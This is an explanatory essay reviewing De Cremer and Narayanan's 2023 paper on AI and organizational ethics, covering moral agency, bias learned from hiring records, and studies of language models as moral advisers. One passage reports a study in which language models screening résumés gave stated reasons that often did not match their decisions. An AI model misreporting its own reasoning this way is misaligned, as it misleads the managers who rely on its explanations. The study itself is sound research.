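# David De Cremer and Devesh Narayanan on whether AI tools can make organizations more ethical

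## The paper, its authors and the view it opposes

Companies use artificial intelligence to screen job applicants, set work schedules, score borrowers and advise managers. Researchers in AI ethics ask whether such systems are fair, who is responsible for their mistakes and whether anyone can explain their outputs. In *How AI tools can—and cannot—help organizations become more ethical*, published in Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence on 22 June 2023, De Cremer and Narayanan ask whether AI can make an organization behave better. They argue that AI cannot do this by making the ethical decisions itself, but that it can help people see how they have been making those decisions. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiment or survey, and no firm that has tried their remedy.

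De Cremer and Narayanan both worked at the National University of Singapore's business school at the time of the paper, in its Centre on AI Technology for Humankind. De Cremer is a behavioural scientist who told Northeastern Global News' *Business leaders should use human-centered approaches to AI adoption, Northeastern dean says* that his background is in behavioural economics, social psychology and neuroscience, and that he studies how AI affects businesses and society, not how to build it. Nine days after the paper appeared, he became dean of the D'Amore-McKim School of Business at Northeastern University in Boston. The Huntington News' *COE, DMSB deans to leave positions July 1* (2026) reported an internal email announcing that he would step down on 1 July 2026.

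Devesh Narayanan earned a degree in mechanical engineering and then a master's in philosophy, both in Singapore, and entered a doctoral programme at Stanford in autumn 2023, according to Stanford University's *Devesh Narayanan*. MINT Research's *Devesh Narayanan* lists among his interests how AI developers think about the moral side of their own work. He and De Cremer wrote the paper together, but the idea was De Cremer's and goes back to his earlier work.

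### The argument in outline

De Cremer and Narayanan argue that AI has no moral agency, meaning the capacity to act on one's own moral reasons and be answerable for what one does, and that more data or computing power will not supply it. Responsibility for ethical decisions therefore has to stay with people. But in their view people are not yet good enough at ethics to carry it, because predictable limits of human thinking lead even well-meaning managers to act against their own values. They think AI can help because a system trained on human behaviour reproduces human biases and so makes them visible, like a mirror. They want managers to study those biases, work out why they and their organizations go wrong, and learn to decide better. They call this learning "ethical upskilling".

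These steps do not all depend on one another. A manager could learn something from a biased hiring model even if some future AI turned out to have moral agency. A reader could also agree that AI lacks moral agency but doubt that managers will learn much from looking at a model's outputs.

The authors set their proposal against a rival outlook that they call the "technosolutionist paradigm", and they compare the two on four points:

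| Point of comparison | Technosolutionist paradigm | Collaborative paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| What AI does in an ethical decision | It takes the place of the person who decides | It gives people information from which they learn to decide better |
| What AI is, morally | A moral agent that can rise above human morality | A mirror of human bias and moral flaws |
| What deciding ethically requires | Getting good outcomes over bad ones and following rules fixed in advance | Coping with new situations, meaning to do right and answering for the result |
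| What happens to people | They lean on AI more and more, feel less responsible and may lose their moral judgement | They improve with training and act ethically more reliably |

The technosolutionist column combines views that people can easily hold separately. A company that writes fixed rules for its engineers need not think that its software is a moral agent. If anything, it assumes the opposite, since it expects the engineers to follow the rules. It therefore helps to consider De Cremer and Narayanan's complaint about rules separately from their complaint about technology.

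### Ethics by principles

Most public work on AI ethics has consisted of writing principles. The European Union, the government of Singapore, Google and Microsoft have all issued similar sets, in which fairness, transparency and accountability recur. The list in Google's *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) is typical. In 2018 Google committed to making AI that benefits society, avoids unfair bias, is safe, is accountable to people, protects privacy, meets high scientific standards and is offered only for uses that fit the other six principles. It also ruled out some applications, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms.

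One familiar objection is that nobody can enforce such promises. De Cremer and Narayanan cite the ethicist Thilo Hagendorff, who calls principles weak for this reason, and they mention the related worry of "ethics-washing", the use of vague moral language to cover up wrongdoing. Google's own list gives the objection some support, since a company can rewrite a voluntary code whenever it likes. Google Cloud's short training course, *Introduction to Responsible AI*, now teaches three principles where there used to be seven.

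De Cremer and Narayanan think principles have a more basic problem than enforcement. In their view, principles are a way of judging what a decision-maker decided, and they leave out how and why. People turn their verdicts on past cases into rules for future ones, which De Cremer and Narayanan call a "law of ethics" approach. A bank, for example, might have a rule that approval rates for two groups of borrowers may differ by no more than five percentage points. One manager meets the rule by looking hard at why good applicants were failing, while another rejects a few people from the favoured group at random. Both comply, but only the first has made anything like an ethical decision. The rule also doesn't help either manager with a case that its writers never thought of.

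This is a good point about rules, but it fits the actual documents less well than De Cremer and Narayanan suggest. Accountability and transparency largely concern how a decision is made, and Google's list includes explanations and a chance to appeal. The people who write principles have often wanted better-trained people too. In *AI4People*, one of the best-known such frameworks, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) recommended better training for company boards and new teaching on the ethical impact of AI. Even a director at Google's cloud division agreed. In *Taking care of business with Responsible AI*, Frey (2020) advised other firms to have "No ethics checklist" and said that Google's principles rarely give direct answers about how to build a product.

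De Cremer and Narayanan's narrower claim, which they state early on, still holds: principles will not be enough *if* the goal is to hand ethical decisions over to AI. That counts against researchers who try to build moral rules into machines as design constraints, but much less against a code that people are meant to interpret. Alpsancar (2023) takes a similar position in *What is AI Ethics?* She divides AI ethics in practice into setting rules, following them and checking compliance. She argues that each of these needs constant reflection, which is compatible with keeping the rules.

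### Ethics as a technical service

De Cremer and Narayanan also argue against technosolutionism, the writer Evgeny Morozov's term for the habit of treating social and ethical problems as faults that better technology will fix. They believe that large technology companies have taught business leaders this habit. If a hiring system turns out to be biased, the leader's instinct is to repair the system, which seems easier than retraining the people whose decisions it learned from. They expect this habit to lead people to credit AI with humanlike powers and intentions, which they call "magical thinking". They also expect employees to lose track of who is responsible for a decision made with AI, and so disengage from its moral consequences.

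Their main example is Google, which they say promoted "ethics-as-a-service" in 2020. *AI regrets?*, a Biometric Update news item, outlines the plan. Google had already advised some clients. Its first offering might show customers what ethical problems with AI look like, and later ones might audit their products. There were no prices and no start date.

The example supports De Cremer and Narayanan's point less well than they suggest. Frey's account of Google's approach, published that September, does not contain the phrase "ethics-as-a-service". She describes committees of people, some with a background in philosophy or social science, arguing over products case by case. The phrase also doesn't have to mean a technical fix, since Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021) used it in *Ethics as a Service* for their own proposal for putting AI ethics into practice.

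In another case, Google declined to fix the technology at all. According to Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021), a review committee considered possible products for judging creditworthiness in 2019 and concluded that, with the data and methods then available, they could disadvantage people by gender and race. The committee confirmed this in 2020. Another committee turned down many custom projects of the same kind, and Google Cloud then paused all such work.

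Some of the record does fit the authors' picture. In 2020 Google ran workshops on responsible AI for seven clients in healthcare, banking and education. It shared software tools with them, and the workshops produced technology pilots. All of this is Google's own account, and people who worked there have been less impressed. In 2021 the company promised to double its AI ethics research staff. A year later Alex Hanna, who had since left, told Tech Brew in *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light* (2022) that the plan had seemed more like marketing than reality. Google replied that the teams were still growing. But doubts about Google's sincerity are not evidence that it persuaded its customers to stop thinking about ethics.

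De Cremer and Narayanan base that larger claim, about what business leaders believe, mostly on their own experience of them. They may be right, and De Cremer does teach and advise executives. But Darden's *Ethics is the defining issue for the future of AI* (2026), from the University of Virginia's business school, points to a more mundane explanation. It includes the complaint that many companies still treat ethics as optional. Such a company has neglected ethics rather than delegated it to a machine, and its managers would have little reason to examine their own conduct.

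De Cremer has since continued to argue against delegation. In his 2024 book *The AI-Savvy Leader*, he tells executives to take an active part in adopting AI rather than leave it to technical experts.

### The 2021 paper with Garry Kasparov

De Cremer and Kasparov (2021) had published much of the argument two years earlier in *The ethical AI—paradox*, a four-page opinion paper that the journal AI and Ethics accepted four days after receiving it. Garry Kasparov is the chess grandmaster who lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. He and De Cremer met at a conference and went on to write several articles about people working with machines. The paradox in the title is that better technology calls for more human responsibility, when one might expect less.

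The mirror comparison also appears in the 2021 paper, which says that complaining about bias in AI is like complaining about one's reflection. The authors illustrate this with A-levels, the British school-leaving exams. An algorithm that predicted results partly from each school's past record marked down many students, particularly at poorer schools. They also mention Google's ethics-as-a-service and make the comparison with chess. A programmer can write a program that plays chess far better than the programmer does, but they deny that anyone can build a machine more ethical than its makers in the same way. They end by asking for ethics training alongside the digital training that governments were already promoting.

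They also borrow a distinction from the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote in 1976 that a computer can decide but cannot choose. Deciding means carrying out a selection that someone has programmed, while choosing requires judgement, which Weizenbaum reserved for people. De Cremer and Kasparov apply this to a report that a military drone had attacked people without a specific order. They write that the drone decided to attack, but people had chosen to load it with targets and coordinates. Blaming the drone would be like saying that a gun fired itself after someone pulled the trigger. The comparison works well for the person who launched the drone, but less well for a target that nobody picked out in advance, which is the case that made the report news.

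In their 2021 paper, De Cremer and Kasparov said that people could learn from the mirror but hardly explained how. The 2023 paper describes three ways to do so: using large-scale data, which can reveal patterns no one would notice case by case; running counterfactual tests, which change one input, such as an applicant's gender, to see whether the output changes; and using interpretability methods to find out which factors and internal steps produce an output. De Cremer and Narayanan use the name "AI-in-the-loop" for this arrangement, in which a person decides and AI only supplies information about possible bias. In a companion article the same year, they made the case to business schools for ethical upskilling.

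The claim about machines also became much bolder between the two papers. In 2021, De Cremer and Kasparov wrote of AI "in its current capacity" and of technology "as it exists today", so someone who holds their view can change their mind as the technology improves. In 2023, De Cremer and Narayanan said that no future breakthrough will make AI an ethical decision-maker, a claim that has to be true of any AI that anyone could ever build. The 2021 paper relied on Weizenbaum's distinction. De Cremer and Narayanan do not cite him and rely instead on intention, care and responsibility.

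### How a model learns from past decisions

Both papers rely on the idea that AI reveals only what was already in its data. Knowing how training works helps explain why this is plausible and where it gets complicated.

Take a company that wants software to rank job applicants. It collects old applications and attaches to each one a label, 1 if the company hired the person and 0 if it did not. A model is a formula with many adjustable numbers that turns an application into a score between 0 and 1. Training compares each score *p* with the true label *y*, computes a penalty for the mismatch and adjusts the numbers to make the average penalty smaller. A common penalty is

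−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)],

which is small when the score is close to the label and grows quickly when it is far off.

Now suppose that 100 men and 100 women with the same qualifications applied in the past, and that the company hired 60 of the men and 30 of the women. The score that minimizes the average penalty is 0.6 for the men and 0.3 for the women. If the model gave the women 0.6 as well, its average penalty on them would rise from about 0.61 to about 0.79, and further training would push the score back down. The model learns to discriminate without anyone writing a rule against women, because it is trained to match the company's past decisions, which were discriminatory. Something similar seems to have happened at Amazon. IMD's *How organizations navigate AI ethics* recounts that Amazon shut down a recruiting tool after discovering that it had learned not to select women.

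De Cremer and Narayanan add that people shape a model at every stage. Engineers decide what problem it should solve and what counts as an error, and largely unseen "ghost workers" label and clean the data. In their primer, they mistakenly describe unsupervised learning as giving a model a reward or cost function to optimize. That is closer to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things out and receives a score. Unsupervised learning means finding structure in data that has no labels. Having a cost function doesn't distinguish it from supervised learning, since the supervised hiring model above has one too.

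The slip matters a little because rewards are central to the systems that most people now know as AI. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, first learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of writing. At this stage it resembles the hiring model, since its target is whatever people wrote. Developers then do post-training, which is meant to shape how the model behaves. They may train it on examples of good answers, or have people or other models compare pairs of answers and adjust the model towards the preferred kind.

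In post-training, a language model learns to match what its developers, or the people they employ, think it *should* do, whereas the hiring model learns to match what managers did. De Cremer and Narayanan mention GPT-3 and GPT-4 in their introduction, but their main text doesn't describe this step. They could fairly reply that post-training also introduces human choices and biases. But those choices are made by an AI company and its raters, so a firm that asks a general chatbot to assess its applicants will learn very little about its own past hiring unless it also gives the chatbot its own records.

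## Moral agency: why the authors say AI cannot make ethical decisions

A company might hope that a chatbot, whose post-training aims at what people think it *should* do, could take over some of its ethical decisions. De Cremer and Narayanan think that no training could make it fit for this. They spread their reasons over several pages, but the argument comes to this:

1. An ethical decision takes moral agency, an intention to do right, responsibility for the result and the ability to respond to new situations. Producing good outcomes is not enough.
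2. AI has no mental states, so it has no intentions and cannot bear responsibility.
3. Machine learning reveals nothing that was not already in its data, so it fails when a case is new.
4. No future breakthrough will change this.

They conclude that AI cannot be an ethical decision-maker, and that responsibility for ethical decisions must stay with people.

The claim about mental states and the claim about new cases are independent, so an objection to one doesn't weaken the other. If ethical decisions require intentions and AI has none, then AI can't make them, however well it copes with new cases. And a system that couldn't cope with new cases would decide badly even if it had a mind.

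### What an ethical decision requires

The first premise is more about the person who decides than about the decision. De Cremer and Narayanan expect that person to understand her responsibilities, care about other people and consult an "internal moral compass" when no precedent fits. Suppose two managers each give a sick employee a month's paid leave, one because the employee needs it and the other because he is afraid of a lawsuit. Most people would think better of the first manager, although both made the same decision. A principle from the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, which Véliz (2021) draws on in *Moral zombies*, explains why: people deserve praise for doing the right thing only if they did it for the reasons that make it right.

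Motives also matter to an organization because good intentions make good conduct more reliable. A manager motivated by fear of lawsuits, for example, will probably be less generous to an employee who can't afford a lawyer. De Cremer and Narayanan ask for "robust" intentions that persist in unfamiliar circumstances. But a firm that needs reliability could in principle get it from something other than intentions. Their premise about intentions is convincing on who deserves moral credit, but less convincing on what a firm needs to treat people well.

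De Cremer and Narayanan contrast this kind of judgement with research that builds moral rules into machines. One of their examples is a 2017 paper by Vincent Conitzer, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Jana Schaich Borg and others. All three later worked on *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), which partly supports De Cremer and Narayanan's criticism. The researchers interviewed 20 members of the American public about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Four changed their opinions during the conversation, and six were unsure of their judgements. Ten used thresholds or similar devices, so that age, for example, might count only beyond a certain point. A model that assumes stable preferences and adds up a fixed weight for each factor would miss much of this.

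Language models don't work from a list of weights like that, and at least one leading developer has moved away from detailed rules. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values and retired much of the detailed guidance on style. The company argued in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that more capable models need judgement in situations its instructions don't cover. It still sets firm boundaries and wants people to oversee the models. One of the five values is care, which De Cremer and Narayanan regard as a deeply human attribute. Their picture of machine ethics as obedience to fixed rules no longer fits what OpenAI is trying to build, though they could fairly reply that caring behaviour is not the same as caring, and that a company's hopes for its models don't prove how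 the models behave.

### Agency without a mind

De Cremer and Narayanan say that an agent acts with intent only if it has mental states and an awareness that move it to pursue a goal. They think AI has neither. They spend little time on whether agency needs a mind, which philosophers have disputed for years. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), whom De Cremer and Narayanan cite, describe two camps in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*. On the standard view, a moral agent must be rational, free and conscious. Deborah Johnson, who defends this view, distinguishes behaviour, which merely has causes, from action, which comes from the agent's own beliefs and desires. Functionalists think that the right pattern of behaviour is enough for moral agency.

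Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, give the clearest functionalist account. They count a system as an agent if it responds to its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. A hiring system that scores applications as they arrive, re-ranks old ones overnight and adjusts its scoring when managers overrule it would meet all three conditions at a suitable level of description. In what they call "mind-less morality", Floridi and Sanders then set a moral threshold on what an observer can measure. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any of them violates it.

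Floridi and Sanders's account challenges De Cremer and Narayanan's argument less than it seems to, because it separates being a moral agent from being responsible. Floridi and Sanders could call the hiring system an evil agent and still hold the company responsible. For De Cremer and Narayanan, a moral agent must also be able to answer for what it does. Much of this dispute is over what "agent" means. Behdadi and Munthe complain that confusion about key concepts makes it unclear whether the two sides are addressing the same question.

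Véliz thinks only the more demanding meaning makes sense, because calling someone a moral agent already treats them as a proper target of praise and blame. She imagines a "moral zombie", a creature that gives to charity, respects rights and betrays people just as humans do, but feels nothing. In her view it could not be a moral agent, because one has to have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it. If the zombie steps off someone's foot when told that it hurts, it is unclear whether that person's pain was its reason for moving. Véliz thinks algorithms are in the same position. A robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction, since it has no idea what aching arms feel like.

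Véliz explains why feelings should matter to responsibility, which De Cremer and Narayanan do not. Some of her supporting observations are out of date, though. She wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only programme it, but anyone can now type a reason into a chatbot and get a different answer. Véliz could reply that the chatbot only imitates a persuaded person. She may be right, but then its behaviour no longer counts as evidence either way, and her argument depends on whether moral agency needs feeling.

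Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that moral agency does not require consciousness. Ordinary beliefs, desires and intentions often come with no feeling. A traveller's belief that Switzerland is a country helps explain why she takes her passport to Zurich, even if she feels nothing about it. A teacher can also want a whiteboard marker without feeling anything. If so, a system without feelings could still have intentions, provided it had internal states that played the same role. Semler argues that having moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and understanding morality don't require consciousness either. The argument is easier to accept for intentions than for understanding, where Véliz's point about pain is somewhat persuasive.

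Semler doesn't claim that existing AI systems have moral concepts, and De Cremer and Narayanan may well be right that the hiring software of 2023 had no intentions. But the observation that software is not conscious does not by itself show that AI cannot make ethical decisions.

Companies are a difficult case for De Cremer and Narayanan. As Semler notes, many philosophers hold that a corporation can be a moral agent although it has no consciousness of its own, and De Cremer and Narayanan want organizations to become "more ethical". They could reply that a company at least has conscious members, but so does a company that uses AI. In *Responsible (use of) AI* (2023), Lyons, Hobbs and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory reach a similar position. They warn that calling AI "ethical" leads people to expect guaranteed good behaviour from it, and they place responsibility more on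 the combination of people and AI than on the AI itself.

Behdadi and Munthe would rather drop the question of what makes something a moral agent and ask how far people should include AI in practices such as assigning responsibility. Véliz finds this unsatisfying because she thinks who should answer for a harm depends on whether the AI is an agent. Behdadi and Munthe's question is easier for a company to act on, though. A company doesn't need a theory of consciousness to decide who will investigate a rejected applicant's complaint and who will pay if the complaint is justified.

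### New cases

De Cremer and Narayanan accept that machine learning finds patterns no person could see, but they deny that it reveals anything not already in the data. Since they believe that "every ethical decision is a new decision", they infer that AI cannot make one.

Recent work in mathematics casts doubt on this premise. OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounted in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of setting true-or-false variables so that every condition in a list of short conditions holds. Under the hypothesis, the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for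 3-SAT*, and reported that one of its models had found the core algorithm with no human input. Many results in the field had assumed that no such algorithm existed.

A defender of the premise could say that the training data "contained" the algorithm because the algorithm follows logically from mathematics in that data. The premise may be true in that sense, but it gives no reason to expect AI to fail at new moral cases, since their answers may also follow from what people have already written about fairness, promises and harm. If "contained" means that someone had already stated the result, the premise is false.

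The refutation doesn't show that AI has good moral judgement either. A proof checker can verify a proof whatever produced it, so developers can let a model make many attempts and keep the ones that pass. No such checker exists for whether a firm should close its least profitable factory. People disagree about both the answer and what would make it right.

An early program called MedEthEx ran into this difficulty. As *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* recounts, a medical ethicist trained it on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, she rated how strongly four duties applied, including respect for the patient's autonomy and avoiding harm, and said which response was right. The program then searched for a procedure that fit all her verdicts and used it to advise on new cases. It could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so although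 it went beyond its examples, it only approximated one person's judgement.

### Language models as moral advisers

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) later had Americans rate moral advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. In their paper, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, they report that participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but saw no significant difference in nuance. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people took part and the comparison covered 50 dilemmas.

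Some of those columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this by using 20 dilemmas that the column published after GPT-4 was released in March 2023. Their study is therefore the better test of the claim about new cases. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style. The judges were a panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, 69 MBA students and 100 people from an online platform. None of the judges knew who had written which answer.

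Some judges rated single answers for usefulness from 1 to 7. GPT-4's answers averaged 0.11 points higher, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Other judges chose between the two answers and picked GPT-4's 57% of the time. The online group chose it 59.6% of the time, the experts 55.5% and the MBA students 51.3%. Neither of the last two figures differs reliably from an even split. The expert panel was small, so its result is only weak evidence that experts found the two answers equally good, but it gives no sign that they saw flaws the other judges had missed.

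In a second experiment with 642 people, Meincke and colleagues found that much of the resistance was to the idea of AI advice. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% preferred a human adviser. Among people who read both answers, 53.2% preferred the human one when the sources were labelled, and 46.3% did when they were not.

All these numbers measure readers' impressions of advice, which good writing can improve without improving the ethics. In an earlier experiment, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributed the model's apparent superiority to its style. Meincke and colleagues partly addressed this concern by matching styles. Readers also can't tell from a single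 answer whether the model would judge consistently across cases. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) give a reason to doubt that it would in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*.

Models also don't just return the average human judgement. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* posed dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare and measured how strongly each feature of the people at risk swayed the choice. For most of the GPT-4o models, obeying the law had an effect of 0.8 and age an effect of 0.2, compared with 0.4 and 0.5 for human respondents. Whether these differences are improvements is a moral question. Models are commonly scored by comparing their answers with human ones, as Jiao, Murali and colleagues (2025) do in *LLM Ethics Benchmark*, but this can't settle the question because a model could lose marks for judging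 better than people.

De Cremer and Narayanan could point out that people who write to an advice column have already noticed a moral problem and picked out the relevant facts. A manager reading a routine staffing report has to notice the problem first, and these studies don't test that. De Cremer and Narayanan might also say that the later dilemmas were not really new because the letters resemble older ones, but this reply is less plausible because it fits poorly with their view that every ethical decision is new.

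### Every AI that anyone could build

De Cremer and Narayanan's claim that future breakthroughs will make no difference is about the concepts of intention, care and responsibility, which they call "deeply human attributes". It is not a forecast about performance, so no experiment on advice could test it.

De Cremer and Narayanan may mean that only humans can have these attributes by definition. That would make their claim true by definition, but it wouldn't explain why a machine with everything else that makes a person responsible should fall short just because it isn't human. Or they may mean that no machine could ever have mental states, which would need an argument about minds that they don't give. The works they cite on what AI cannot understand, all from 2020 and 2021, support complaints that it fails to draw analogies and has trouble with context and symbolism. Those look like weaknesses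 that better technology could reduce.

De Cremer and Narayanan might find support in Johnson's argument that computers will remain products of human behaviour, institutions and decisions, however independently they come to behave. But genes and culture shape people too, and for this reason Véliz, who otherwise sides with De Cremer and Narayanan, says that being programmed is not the problem. She suggests that perhaps only beings with biological bodies can feel, but allows that machines may one day resemble people closely enough to call for caution. She defends only the conditional claim that if a system feels nothing, it is not a moral agent. De Cremer and Narayanan could adopt that claim, or limit their own to present technology, without having to change their advice to companies.

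### Agents, outcomes and accountability

De Cremer and Narayanan conflate three conclusions: that AI is not a moral agent, that AI cannot be more ethical than the people who make and use it, and that people must remain accountable.

"More ethical" can describe an agent's character or the outcomes for the people affected. If AI is not a moral agent, it has no character to compare with anyone's, but it may still produce better outcomes. Lyons and colleagues describe a system that the US Air Force introduced on its F-16 fighters in 2014. When an aircraft is on course to hit the ground, the system takes control, levels the wings and pulls up. The system has no intentions towards the pilots, but by 2023 it had saved 13 of them.

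Avoiding a crash is hardly a moral dilemma, but software can also treat people more fairly than a manager does. If a manager gives the worst shifts to the people he dislikes, a program that assigns shifts by lottery will produce a fairer rota, even though it doesn't care about anyone. De Cremer and Narayanan would credit whoever chose the lottery, since they think any verdict on an outcome depends on the intentions of the people using the system. That is a reasonable way to assign credit, but it also means accepting that a decision by software can treat employees better than the manager's own decision did. They argue separately that biased data will stop AI from surpassing its makers, but this doesn't follow from anything about agency.

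Véliz gives a practical reason for keeping people accountable. If people blame the algorithm, those who designed, commissioned and deployed it escape blame and have less reason to be careful. Locking a robot in a cell would punish nobody, because the robot doesn't value its freedom. Both points would hold even for a system that gave excellent advice in every unfamiliar situation.

But AI's lack of moral agency doesn't by itself make humans accountable for its decisions. A hurricane isn't a moral agent either, and usually nobody is to blame for one. Holding a manager responsible for an AI system's decision also requires some fact about the manager, such as that she chose to use the system or could have checked its output.

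De Cremer and Narayanan also blur the difference between making a decision and answering for it when they say that ethical decision-making must stay "in human hands". A finance director answers for accounts that other people and their software prepared. A firm could likewise let AI make certain decisions and name in advance a person who will answer for them. Whether that person would feel responsible or check the decisions depends on how people behave when they delegate.

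## AI as a mirror of an organization's biases

De Cremer and Narayanan compare AI to a mirror to explain why software without moral agency so often produces discriminatory decisions. They argue that a system trained on large amounts of data about human behaviour learns how people decide, "biases and all". Logg (2019), in *Using Algorithms to Understand the Biases in Your Organization*, had already used the comparison for Amazon's recruiting tool. She wrote that blaming the algorithm is like blaming a mirror for a bruise on your forehead, and that throwing the mirror away won't heal the bruise.

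The mirror comparison combines two claims. The first is that a model trained on people's decisions reproduces their biases, so people can learn about themselves from it. The second is that AI cannot be more ethical than its creators or the society that produced it. The first could be true without the second, since a firm might learn about its past mistakes from one model and use another to avoid them.

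### Chess and the training signal

De Cremer and Narayanan repeat the 2021 paper's contrast between chess, at which a program can surpass people, and ethics, at which they think it cannot. A chess program can play against itself and learn from who won, which the rules decide regardless of anyone's opinion of the moves. A record of past hiring has no such independent test of whether the managers' decisions were right. If they wrongly rejected a good applicant, the record labels her 0, and training penalizes the model for giving her the high score she deserved.

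A model trained to imitate people can outperform them, though. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained models to predict the next move in human chess games. One model, trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, played at about 1500 when the researchers made it almost always choose its most likely move. They explain this as a kind of majority vote, in which the most common move is often better than any one player's choice because weak players blunder in different ways. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and the researchers found that the effect depends on varied data.

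Something similar could happen in hiring. If one manager dislikes long CVs and another distrusts graduates of a rival university, a model trained on everyone's decisions will mostly average these quirks away. But if most managers mark women down, a majority vote preserves the bias and may make it worse. The hiring model described earlier gave men a score of 0.6 and equally qualified women 0.3. A firm that set its cutoff for interviews at 0.5 would interview all the men and none of the women, although its managers used to hire 30% of the women. The mirror claim is most accurate for biases that people in an organization share, which they are probably also least likely to notice in each other.

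### Predicting something other than past decisions

A firm could try to avoid copying its recruiters by training a model to predict something other than whom they would interview. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) tested this with records from a Fortune 500 company that was recruiting consultants, financial analysts and data scientists. The models predicted which applicants would receive and accept a job offer if interviewed. The company hired only 10% of the people its recruiters chose to interview. The researchers estimated that it would have hired 32% of those chosen by a conventional model, but that this model would have cut the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic from 9.4% to 4.2%.

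They then built a model that gave extra credit to applicants whose prospects were uncertain, because a firm learns more from interviewing them. This raised the Black and Hispanic share to 24.3%, with an estimated 27% of interviewees hired. Both models increased the share of women.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI can't improve on the people it learns from. They also show why it is harder to infer an organization's biases from its AI's output: two models with the same starting data and the same target moved the racial mix in opposite directions because of a design choice about uncertainty. As with the shift lottery, De Cremer and Narayanan could credit the people who made that choice, but the firm's hiring would still improve without anyone retraining its recruiters.

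A job offer is still the company's own judgement, so this target is less independent than the result of a chess game. Later job performance may not be a more independent target, because managers' ratings of their staff can be biased too, as Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) warn in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*. Even if output is measured accurately, when a firm treats women badly and they produce less as a result, the model will predict low output from the next woman who applies, and it can't predict how she would do if the firm treated her better.

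The choice of what an algorithm measures can also create a bias that nobody held. *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (Mullainathan, 2019) describes an algorithm that American health systems used to find the patients who most needed extra care. It measured sickness by health spending. Because less is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were. Removing the bias would have more than doubled the number of Black patients who got extra help. Anyone looking for signs of prejudiced doctors in this model could easily have missed the engineering decision that caused the harm.

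### Scale, counterfactual tests and interpretability

De Cremer and Narayanan count scale among their three ways of learning from the mirror, partly because they think AI amplifies human biases and so makes them harder to ignore. This is an odd advantage if it comes from subjecting more people to a biased system. A firm can avoid that by training a model on its old records and studying it without using it to hire anyone.

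Counterfactual tests are more clearly useful. De Cremer and Narayanan hope that managers who use them will also start to ask how their own decisions would have changed if an applicant had been, say, of another race. Kleinberg and colleagues agree that a model is easier to test in this way than a person. A manager asked why she rejected someone may not know, and may make up a reason she believes. An analyst can run the test on a model thousands of times.

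To illustrate interpretability, De Cremer and Narayanan imagine a performance-management system that turns out to monitor low-paid workers more closely, and push them harder, than office staff. They concede that larger models are harder to interpret, that interpretability methods may give a simplified or misleading account of how a model works, and that people may not draw clear ethical lessons from the explanation. Better engineering might help with the first two problems, but it wouldn't settle what a manager should conclude.

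Asking a chatbot to explain itself does not overcome these limits. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) had four language models screen 210 résumés and found that the models' stated reasons often did not match their decisions. A manager who trusted those reasons could draw the wrong conclusions about the model, and even more so about her firm.

### An invented hiring record

In an invented example, 500 men and 500 women with equal qualifications apply to a firm, and its managers hire 60% of the men and 30% of the women. The managers ignore career breaks, which 400 of the women and 100 of the men have taken. The firm then trains one model on the full hiring record and another on the same record without the gender field.

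| Applicants (invented) | Number | Hired | Score with gender field | Score without gender field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, no career break | 400 | 240 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Men, career break | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Women, no career break | 100 | 30 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Women, career break | 400 | 120 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

An analyst tests the model that has the gender field by changing "female" to "male" on a woman's application and leaving everything else the same. The score rises from 0.30 to 0.60. Adding or removing a career break does not change the score. In this case, the model describes the managers' behaviour correctly.

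Without the gender field, the model can only separate people by career break. The firm had hired 270 of the 500 applicants without a break and 180 of the 500 with one, so the model scores them 0.54 and 0.36 respectively. The career break is now a proxy, a variable that stands in for gender because the two are correlated. The gap between men's and women's average scores falls from 0.30 to about 0.11. If the firm interviews the 500 people with the highest scores, it will interview 80% of the men and 20% of the women. The gender test no longer detects any bias, because there is no gender field to switch. De Cremer and Narayanan mention a similar case, in which a credit model that ignores race uses postal codes instead.

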